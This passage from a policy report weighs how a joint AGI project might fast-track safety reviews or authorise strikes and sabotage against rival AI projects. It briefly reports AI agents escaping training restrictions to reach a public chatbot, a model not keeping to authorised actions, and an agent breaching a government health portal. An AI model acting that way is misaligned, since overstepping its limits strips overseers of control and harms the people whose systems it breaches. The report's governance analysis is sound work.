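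Members who dislike an exemption also object on more practical grounds that reviewers could keep adding tests, which would in effect give sceptical allies a veto. An exempt review would therefore need a fixed list of tests and a deadline for the results.

### Rights that no emergency may suspend

Human rights law already separates obligations a government may suspend from those it may not. Article 4 of the UN's 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend many of its obligations when an emergency threatens "the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency and do no more than the situation strictly requires. It must also immediately tell the other parties to the covenant which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends.

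But Article 4 lists seven articles that a government may not suspend, in whole or in part, in any emergency. They include the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, freedom of thought, and a ban on jailing people merely because they can't fulfil a contract. The UN Human Rights Committee explained in 2001 that some rights are on the list because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. A government facing an invasion, for example, has no need to jail debtors. The committee added that governments may not suspend the court procedures that protect the listed rights.

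The founders could use the same reasoning to draw up their own list of actions to forbid even in an emergency. No emergency could require the project to hide test results from some of its members or switch off the monitoring of its own model, since neither would save much time. Other actions, such as releasing the weights of an untested model, belong on the list because nobody can undo them. The treaty would also have to protect the procedure, for instance by forbidding anyone to replace the reviewers during an alarm.

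The argument for skipping safety tests resembles the standard challenge to the ban on torture, in which a prisoner knows where a bomb is hidden. Anyone making either argument assumes that the threat is real, that time is short and that the forbidden act will work, but officials are seldom sure of all three. However, torture always harms its victim, whereas the untested model in the example has a 90% chance of harming nobody. The comparison therefore supports an absolute ban on irreversible steps better than an absolute ban on shorter tests. Even the right to life leaves some room for judgment, because the Covenant forbids only "arbitrary" killing. A treaty could likewise fix the level of safety that a model must reach and let the reviewers choose how to test for it.

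### What AI companies have written about competitors

Several AI companies already have rules for what they may do if a competitor is careless. The most detailed rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that could help cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too.

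If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" this, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer, with information to support that claim. In this report's terms, the clause lets OpenAI lower a standard but not skip a review. A warning that a rival will succeed within three months would not be enough, because it is a prediction. A secret model might count, but OpenAI's summary of the clause mentions only released systems, and confirming what a secret model can do would be very difficult.

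Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI. One weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 and its rival's scored 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective, and so could every other company with the same rule. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

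OpenAI can also take a rival's conduct into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless release elsewhere could therefore make safeguards look sufficient when they otherwise would not, and OpenAI would not have to announce that its judgment had changed. It does promise to publish its reasons for major deployments, so outsiders might notice. To protect safety review, a treaty would have to exclude a rival's conduct from the ordinary test of what counts as safe, as well as from the emergency clause.

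The advisory group only recommends. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision, appoints the group's members and can act without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework also contains a "fast track", but its purpose is the opposite of that of the fast-track clause in a joint project, because it lets staff ask the group to review a report urgently when a new danger has appeared.

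In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and no replacement seems to have appeared by October. The existing rules required OpenAI to halt development of any model with Critical capability until it had specified good enough safeguards for that level. On 7 August, during the rewrite, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. On 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* and described the stronger safeguards it would require. OpenAI had therefore written the standard for continuing in 25 days, when it already had a model it wanted to continue developing. The safeguards may have been good, but a joint project should set its standard for the most dangerous models before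 it has one. Otherwise, a member in a hurry can push for a weak standard without having to lower an existing one.

Anthropic has changed its position more than once. Its October 2024 clause applied even if a less careful developer was only about to pass a dangerous threshold, so a three-month warning might have been enough to trigger it. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced that approach. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and now commits to delay only while it has a significant lead. OpenAI's safeguards, by contrast, stay in place until somebody confirms that a rival has behaved badly. In a joint project, a rule like Anthropic's would remove the tests once a rival came close, which is the situation the members are arguing about.

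Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

| Company and version | What triggers the exception | Who decides | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A confirmed High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | The change, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective |
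| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | No significant lead over competitors | Anthropic's leadership | Regular reports on risk and a safety roadmap |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers not adopting similar protocols | Google's internal review bodies | No specific announcement |

OpenAI's version is the best starting point for a treaty because it requires confirmation and a public admission. The founders would need to replace its relative minimum with a fixed one and take the decision away from whoever wants to deploy.

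### The hydrogen bomb decision

Governments have had to choose between caution and speed before. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. At the end of October, all eight members present advised against it, although they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to propose a worldwide pledge against it first, which countries could check by watching for tests.

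Three of the five commissioners also opposed the programme. Edward Teller, the physicist who had worked longest on the idea, supported it, as did the military chiefs and influential members of Congress. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met three senior officials for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, heard that they could, and ordered the work to go ahead.

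Nobody yet had a working design for a hydrogen bomb. Calculations in 1950 suggested that the existing design would fail, and Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one only in early 1951. The United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have held back until the Soviet test of August 1953 and still built a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union. In the worst case he thought plausible, it would have been behind for a short time. He didn't think a short delay would have put the country in danger, because by 1953 it had more than a thousand atomic bombs and had tested one of 500 kilotons.

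York had the benefit of hindsight, and he had to guess how quickly the Americans would have caught up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Waiting would probably not have prevented the Soviet bomb, but York claimed that the United States would have risked little by trying. A short Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs would have mattered little against a thousand American atomic bombs. Waiting may be riskier with AI, because a rival whose AI improves itself might extend a short lead every week.

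In March 1954 the American programme tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had misjudged how one ingredient of the fuel would behave. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. More time might not have prevented the error, but the test shows how wrong some of the world's best physicists could be about their own untested design.

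### Overlapping the stages: Covid vaccines

In 2020 vaccine developers went much faster than usual without dropping the main test. Companies normally finish one stage of trials before paying for the next, and build factories only when they expect approval. For Covid, they ran stages together, regulators read results as they came in, and governments paid for doses that they would have thrown away if the vaccines had failed, so most of the extra risk was financial.

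Pfizer and BioNTech still injected more than 43,000 people in their main trial. Of the first 170 volunteers who caught Covid at least a week after their second dose, 162 had received a placebo and 8 the vaccine. In October 2020, despite resistance from the White House, the American regulator asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. It authorised the vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus.

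Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after trying it on 76 people, without waiting for the main trial. The vaccine later appeared to work well in a larger trial, although some scientists questioned the data. The decision seems to have turned out well, but Russian officials couldn't have known that it would from testing 76 volunteers.

People died of Covid while the trials ran. By the time of the approval, thousands of Americans were dying each day, and some economists had argued for approving vaccines earlier or infecting volunteers on purpose to get faster results. Even full trials missed some harm. Regulators discovered rare blood clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine only in 2021, after millions of people had received it, and many countries then restricted its use. If a project deployed a very capable AI and then discovered a rare flaw, it might not be able to withdraw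 the AI.

A joint project could overlap its safety checks in the same way. Suppose its ten-week review consists of three weeks of automated tests, four weeks of attacks by experts, and three weeks of checks on how the model behaves during long tasks. Three teams working at once would finish in four weeks without dropping any of these. In the earlier example, the chance of deploying a flawed model would stay at 2%, and if a rival were certainly near, total risk would fall to 19.6%, lower than for any option in the table. But the project would need to have the extra testers and chips in place before the alarm. And if one team found a flaw, engineers would have to change the model, and the other teams might have to start again.

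### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies stopped some of their work, though AI companies sometimes argue that they can't stop while competitors continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's main reasons were the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra's cyber capability. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. It wrote that new security rules for its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

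OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in late September, after an agent in training got past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI complained that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, names Astra as a model the company was holding back.

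On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, which is how reliably it does what people intend. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

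The 2026 estimates of the American lead over China ranged from four to eight months. The next table compares the pauses with both ends of that range.

| Delay | Length | Share of an eight-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | 2 weeks | 6% | 12% |
| OpenAI's most capable models, from September | Unclear | – | – |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, by 18 November | At least 18 days | 7% or more | 15% or more |
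| Anthropic's pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 17% or more | 35% or more |
| The joint project's tests | 10 weeks | 29% | 58% |

These shares probably overstate the lead lost, because a company that pauses one kind of training can continue other research. But American rivals are closer than Chinese ones. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

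The pauses show that developers can stop for weeks while competitors are close behind. They are weaker evidence of what developers would do in a breakout. Nobody had told either company that a rival was three months from a decisive capability, and OpenAI would have faced heavy criticism if it had carried on after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's delay is more impressive because it followed no incident, and with a lead of a few months, the company's own policy might not have required it. But both companies are describing their own conduct and have an interest in looking responsible.

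Both have since asked for rules that would bind everyone. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training and deployment when the risk is unacceptable. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability, but leaves open how anyone would enforce this. If a rival accepted such a rule and outsiders could verify compliance, a joint project would have much less reason to weaken its own tests.

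### A technical board with no say in strategy

A treaty that protects safety review must also specify who carries it out. For an American government project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts, with binding powers granted by Congress. The board would approve or refuse each training run at a new scale and each use of a new model for listed kinds of research. As far as possible, it would judge only whether a step was technically safe. Others would decide how to use the AI and how to deal with foreign rivals.

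Before each major step, the developers would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. The board could therefore block the step without proving that the model was dangerous. OpenAI now applies a similar rule to alarms from its monitoring system. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

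A narrow board of this kind would be hard to manipulate with secret intelligence, because a hawkish member's claim that the rival was three months away would have no bearing on whether the model was safe. The advisers of 1949 had no such protection. Their critics complained that a technical committee had strayed into morality and strategy. The complaint had some merit, since the committee's technical finding was that the hydrogen bomb would probably work. But if the advisers had been confined to that finding, they would have had little ground to object to the bomb. A joint project would therefore still need the founders' vote on deployment, where an ally could argue that a safe model would serve a bad purpose.

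Safety and strategy are also hard to separate. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set the level of acceptable risk, and cites American nuclear regulation, under which designers must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. But the acceptable level depends partly on what happens if the project waits. A 2% chance of catastrophe would be reckless if no rival were close, but might be worth taking if a rival's system carried a 30% chance. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no bright line between safety and strategy, and that worry about competitors could unintentionally influence the board's tolerance for risk.

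The founders could reduce this problem by setting the limit themselves. Suppose six of the nine agreed in the treaty that the project may not deploy a model with more than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The board would only estimate that chance. In a real breakout, six founders could raise the limit to 5% after seeing the board's estimate. They would lower the standard openly, and nobody could order the board to skip the estimate.

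That makes the choice of board members very important, because experts disagree widely about such estimates. If one says 1% and another 10%, they will disagree about whether the risk exceeds a 2% limit. Under Intelsat for AGI, appointments to a safety board are on neither list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could fill every seat. The treaty should require six founders to approve each member.

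In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) instead call for binding vetoes over military uses of AI research, held by the communities most exposed to the harm alongside technical experts. In their model, responsibility shared along a chain of six actors is only 13% enforceable, and a veto raises this to 100%. But they assumed the 100% figure, so the model doesn't show that a veto would work. Their proposal is better suited to decisions about how to use an AI model than to judging whether a test result is sound.

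The largest difficulty is that the board may have no solid evidence to judge. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A strict board would refuse every large step until the science improved, which could take years. She accepts this delay and thinks the project should prepare for it. A government that believed a rival was three months from dangerous capability would reject the delay and say that the board had decided the project's strategy by answering a technical question.

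## Acting against an outside project and who may authorize it

A government that can't hurry its own project past a safety board may try to slow the rival down instead. In the disputed three-month warning, the American representative also asks for an operation against the rival's data centres.

Action against a rival is preemptive if it responds to an attack believed to be imminent, and preventive if it stops a danger expected later. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, only preemptive action (which it calls anticipatory self-defence) requires a state to be virtually certain who will attack, when and where. The American representative can't say that the rival plans to attack anyone, so an operation to stop its training run would be preventive.

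### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. A Law Gazette article describes self-defence as the only justification for force that doesn't need the Security Council's approval. Article 51 of the Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and the people doing it may only want a better product.

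Governments that want to act before an attack often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in December 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Attacking a rival three months from dangerous capability wouldn't meet this test, because the danger isn't instant, the members could still talk to the rival or cut off its chips, and their board has time to deliberate.

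Some lawyers think this reading is too strict. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, argues that imminence is only one part of necessity. He would ask three questions:

- Has the adversary threatened or committed an armed attack, or something tantamount to one?
- Have the alternatives to force failed, or are they impracticable?
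- Does competent intelligence indicate that force is needed now?

Under this test, a state could act before an attack was imminent if it was about to lose its last chance to do so, for instance because the adversary would soon be too strong to confront. It would have to give a public account of its evidence on all three questions.

A breakout fits the last-chance argument, because it might be impossible to stop a government that had a superintelligent system, but it doesn't fit the first question well. Oakley would count building an arsenal if its use would threaten another state's existence and the builder had both the intent and the capability to use it. A company that sells coding assistants has shown no such intent, so the members would need evidence of what the rival's government meant to do with the model.

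Founders who endorse the wider test would also give Beijing a legal argument for bombing the joint project. Forethought wants the project to be far ahead of everyone else, so Beijing could argue that it was about to lose its last chance to act.

Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, go further and would let AI systems with physical bodies lawfully authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent. They call this position highly provocative. A joint project should be especially reluctant to act pre-emptively on its own model's advice, since the target would be that model's competitor.

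Lawyers who would keep the imminence requirement worry about proof. Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* points out that a state acting in anticipation has to prove something that hasn't happened yet. It also notes that if two countries in permanent enmity pose a permanent threat to each other, either could claim self-defence at any time. A UN panel took a middle position in 2004. It accepted force against an imminent attack, but said that a government with good evidence of a more distant danger should take the matter to the Security Council.

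Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can decide, before any attack, that something threatens the peace, and then order sanctions or authorise force. It could decide this about a training run. But China can veto such a decision, so the Council would be no help against a Chinese rival. It would be more useful against a company in a country that had no veto and no ally with one. The General Assembly can only recommend action, even under Uniting for Peace.

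The project's board can't authorise an attack that would otherwise be unlawful. If none of its nine member governments has a right to attack, a joint decision doesn't give them one, and the Charter bars regional bodies from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. The United States faced a similar problem in October 1962, when it wanted to stop ships carrying missiles to Cuba. It relied on a vote of the Organization of American States rather than claiming self-defence. Lawyers have disputed that legal basis ever since, but the vote gave the United States valuable political support.

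### Responses short of an attack

**Direct contact.** The mildest response is to ask the rival what it is doing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. A rival's rapid progress is neither, so asking about it would stretch the channel's purpose. The channel would also connect only those two governments. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals, but an incident like that would reach the channel only if the United States or China passed it on.

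The channel was not yet working in mid-November, and VOA's report on the summit later that month gives no sign that it had opened. The consultant Paul Triolo says the two governments would still need technical staff to run it, and he thinks it could remain useful in a tense period if both sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

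Asking the rival for an explanation takes little time. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, a government asked about a suspected violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. Five days is about 5% of a three-month warning. The rival might lie, but the members could check its answer against their other evidence. The greater risk is that by asking, the members would reveal what they know and expose their source.

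The members could demand to inspect the rival's project, but an outsider has no duty to admit inspectors. A refusal would also prove little, because governments also refuse inspections to protect military and commercial secrets. The members could make a refusal more informative by offering to let the rival inspect one of their data centres in return, since a rival with nothing to hide would lose that access by refusing.

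**Trade and chip restrictions.** Governments can restrict exports under their own laws, and the founders control much of the chip supply chain. But a rival three months from success probably has most of the chips it needs, so an export ban would mainly delay its next model. Ending its rental of chips abroad would work faster. The United States still allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, and one argument for doing so is that it would have no such pressure left to apply if it had already cut off everything.

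**Sabotage.** Covert sabotage falls between trade restrictions and open attack. A cyber operation that destroys equipment may legally count as a use of force, and one that merely disrupts it may still violate the other state's sovereignty. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Sabotage is awkward for a joint board because nine governments can't debate an operation and then credibly deny knowing about it. The board will be tempted to leave it to one member, and the others could then face retaliation for an operation they knew nothing about. A treaty should therefore put sabotage under the same voting rule as an open attack.

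*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the United States and China probably would not attack each other's data centres, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. It adds that either might take the risk if the other's AI was evidently going through an intelligence explosion. This is also when somebody would invoke a fast-track clause.

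### Three proposals for stopping a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive. Under MAIM, a state wouldn't try to dominate the others through AI because it would expect them to sabotage its project. The threatened responses range from covert sabotage to open cyberattack and, as a last resort, physical attack. Each government relies on its own spies and decides for itself whether to act, without a council vote.

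*Against racing to AGI* argues that this kind of deterrence is better than a race because it slows both sides down. But it warns that if AI projects learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Better security is desirable for other reasons, above all to prevent the theft of model weights, so fixing that problem would also make MAIM more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme even now.

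A forum post, *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, calls MAIM a "hot war". It objects that Hendrycks and colleagues treat sabotage as the default while dismissing a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". The label is unfair if threats of sabotage work, since nobody then has to carry them out. But governments have no agreed way to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary training run, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Some would probably cross a line without knowing where it was. A joint AGI project far ahead of everyone else would be an obvious target for sabotage.

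Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a member or an outsider if there is credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include cyber operations, seizure of chips and military attack. Except in an emergency, the acting member must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

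The draft requires less evidence than it seems to, because it assumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The attacker therefore doesn't have to show what the developer intended. An unauthorised training run above 10^24 operations would be enough, and DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the United States or China could presumably veto a Council finding against itself, so the review would mainly restrain smaller countries. An outsider has also made no promise not to retaliate.

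Scher and colleagues justify these powers as self-defence, though lawyers who think self-defence requires an imminent threat would reject that justification. They argue that the powers should be written down because a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because the text can also set limits on the powers.

The third proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would extend MAIM. A new international organisation would control most of the computing power used for frontier AI. It could restrict a violator's access to models and chips, and heavier penalties would require larger majorities. A minority of member states, for example about 30%, could switch off dangerous computing. In extreme cases, any state with the means could attack a data centre without a vote.

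The low threshold for the off-switch makes sense, because the members can turn a computer back on after a mistake. The rule for attacks is harder to defend, because a single member can bomb a data centre that it would take three members in ten to switch off. The argument for the rule is that a state needs some remedy if the wrong people take control of the organisation itself, but a state that had simply lost a vote could also use that remedy.

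The strategy would also have European countries threaten outsiders to get them to join. These countries would announce deliberately vague thresholds, such as the automation of a large part of AI research outside a cooperative framework, and say how they might respond. Vague thresholds give them room to choose a response but make it harder for the target to know what to avoid. France has nuclear weapons and is not one of the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI, so under this strategy it might threaten the joint project.

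| Proposal | Who decides | Vote needed | Evidence | Action against non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Each state | None | Whatever its spies find | Yes; there is no membership |
| MIRI's draft | Any member | None beforehand; council review afterwards | Credible evidence, which can be a training run over the limit | Yes |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy, off-switch | Member states | About 30% | Monitoring of chips and their use | Yes, if their chips have the switch |
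| Multi-Sovereign strategy, attack | Any capable state | None | The state's own judgment | Yes |

None of the three requires a vote before an attack. A joint project that wanted one would have to write its own rule.

### What preventive strikes have achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel argued that it had to act before the reactor was running, because bombing a working reactor would spread radiation. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

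The raid destroyed Iraq's reactor, a possible source of plutonium. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons capability before the raid. Afterwards Saddam Hussein committed himself to a bomb and began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The raid therefore seems to have hastened the decision to build a bomb, though it is less clear whether it brought the bomb itself closer. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but nobody knows whether the reactor would have given it one while under international inspection, with French engineers on site.

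Israel's September 2007 raid in eastern Syria is better evidence that preventive strikes can work. It destroyed a building that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, did not rebuild it.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 did more damage but left more uncertainty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been measuring Iran's uranium until Israel attacked on 13 June. The United States joined nine days later. The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. Satellite photographs showed that the main enrichment sites were badly damaged, and the agency found no rise in radiation outside them, but it could not determine where the uranium was or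 how many centrifuges had survived. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants.

American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked early assessment, to two years. The agency had still not verified the uranium stock when the United States and Israel began a larger campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026.

A strike on a data centre could leave even more doubt, because engineers can copy a model's weights to another site before anyone attacks. Replacing the chips would be harder, especially if the project's members controlled the supply, so a strike might delay the rival's next model for a long time, but it would do much less about a model that already existed. And if the rival reacted as Iraq and Iran did, the members would face a more determined opponent and know less about it.

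### Choosing the voting rule

Justifying an attack takes much stronger evidence than justifying a decision to speed up. Suppose, on the scale used for the break-even calculation, that the members would lose 60 points if the rival succeeded, and that a strike has a 40% chance of preventing this. Suppose the strike also has a 20% chance of starting a war in which they lose another 60. The expected loss from war is 12 points whether the alarm is true or false. The expected benefit is 24 points multiplied by the chance that the alarm is true, so the members break even when that chance is 50%. For speeding up, with an added accident risk of 5%, the break-even chance was 17%.

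| Evidence | Chance that the rival is near | Net value of speeding up | Net value of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 17% | +0.2 | −7.8 |
| Two independent warnings | 46% | +8.7 | −1.0 |
| Three independent warnings | 77% | +18.1 | +6.5 |

Retaliation would hurt all the members. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and Japan and South Korea are close to China. A conflict over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also harm every member. If the United States counted the whole benefit of a strike but only its own half of the war damage, leaving out the half its allies would suffer, it would want to strike once the chance reached 25%. Between 25% and 50%, it would favour attacks that made the members as a group worse off. This is the main reason for a high voting threshold, which lets the countries that would suffer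 from such an attack block it.

To compare thresholds, suppose that each of the nine founders, deciding independently, would support a justified strike 90% of the time and an unjustified one 40% of the time.

| Founders needed | Justified strikes approved | Unjustified strikes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 27% |
| 6 | 99% | 10% |
| 7 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 77% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 39% | 0.03% |

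Real founders would share much of their intelligence, so they would make the same mistakes more often than the table suggests. The table also assumes that everyone accepts the result, but the United States can attack with its own forces. Suppose it would ignore one refusal in ten if it took three founders to block a strike (seven votes needed), but half of all refusals if a single founder could block one (nine needed), because it would think that rule unreasonable. About 12% of proposed unjustified strikes would then go ahead under the seven-vote rule and about 50% under the nine-vote rule, so the stricter rule could produce four times as many bad attacks. On these invented numbers, seven of nine is a reasonable compromise.

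In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described two risks that allies face. An ally that firmly supports its partner risks entrapment, or being dragged into a war over interests it doesn't share. If it holds back, it risks abandonment, because the partner may leave or fail to help when needed. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, partly because it feared losing its only dependable ally, and was at war within a month.

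Suppose Japan votes against a strike on a Chinese data centre. If the United States gives way, it may decide the project is not worth staying in, and Japan's vote will have helped cause its ally to abandon it. If the United States attacks anyway, China may retaliate against Japan despite its vote, especially if the attack relied on a model trained in Japan.

The treaty could reduce the risk of entrapment by forbidding members to use the project's models, data centres or shared intelligence in an attack unless seven founders approve. The divided encryption key would help enforce this, since six founders must cooperate to decrypt the weights. The United States could still attack with its own weapons, but its allies could show that they had neither approved the attack nor helped with it.

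### Whether speeding up and striking belong in one clause

The members have reason to discuss both powers at one meeting, because they would have little time and would be relying on the same evidence. The two measures are also partly substitutes, since the project wouldn't need to hurry if a strike would stop the rival, and the members wouldn't need a strike if building their model faster would protect them. But these reasons don't justify authorising both powers in a single declaration.

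With two independent warnings, speeding up gains 8.7 points and a strike loses 1.0. If a single clause covered both, requiring enough evidence for a strike would prevent the project from speeding up when it should, while requiring only enough for speeding up would authorise attacks after a single warning. An ally that wanted more chips for the project would also have to accept the possibility of war to get them. Separate clauses avoid these problems, as long as a vote for one does not count towards the other.

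The harder question is whether the treaty should authorise strikes at all. Scher and colleagues make a reasonable case for authorising them in a treaty that halts dangerous AI, because the countries enforcing the halt would have stopped building it themselves. A joint AGI project, however, would be attacking a rival for work the project was also doing, and would benefit from the rival's loss. Outsiders would have good reason to doubt its motives, even if its alarm was genuine.

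The founders could therefore give the project no authority to order an attack, and use the seven-founder rule only to decide whether a member may use the project's resources in one. A member could still act on a strong claim of self-defence or take it to the Security Council, but would have to make a weak claim in its own name.
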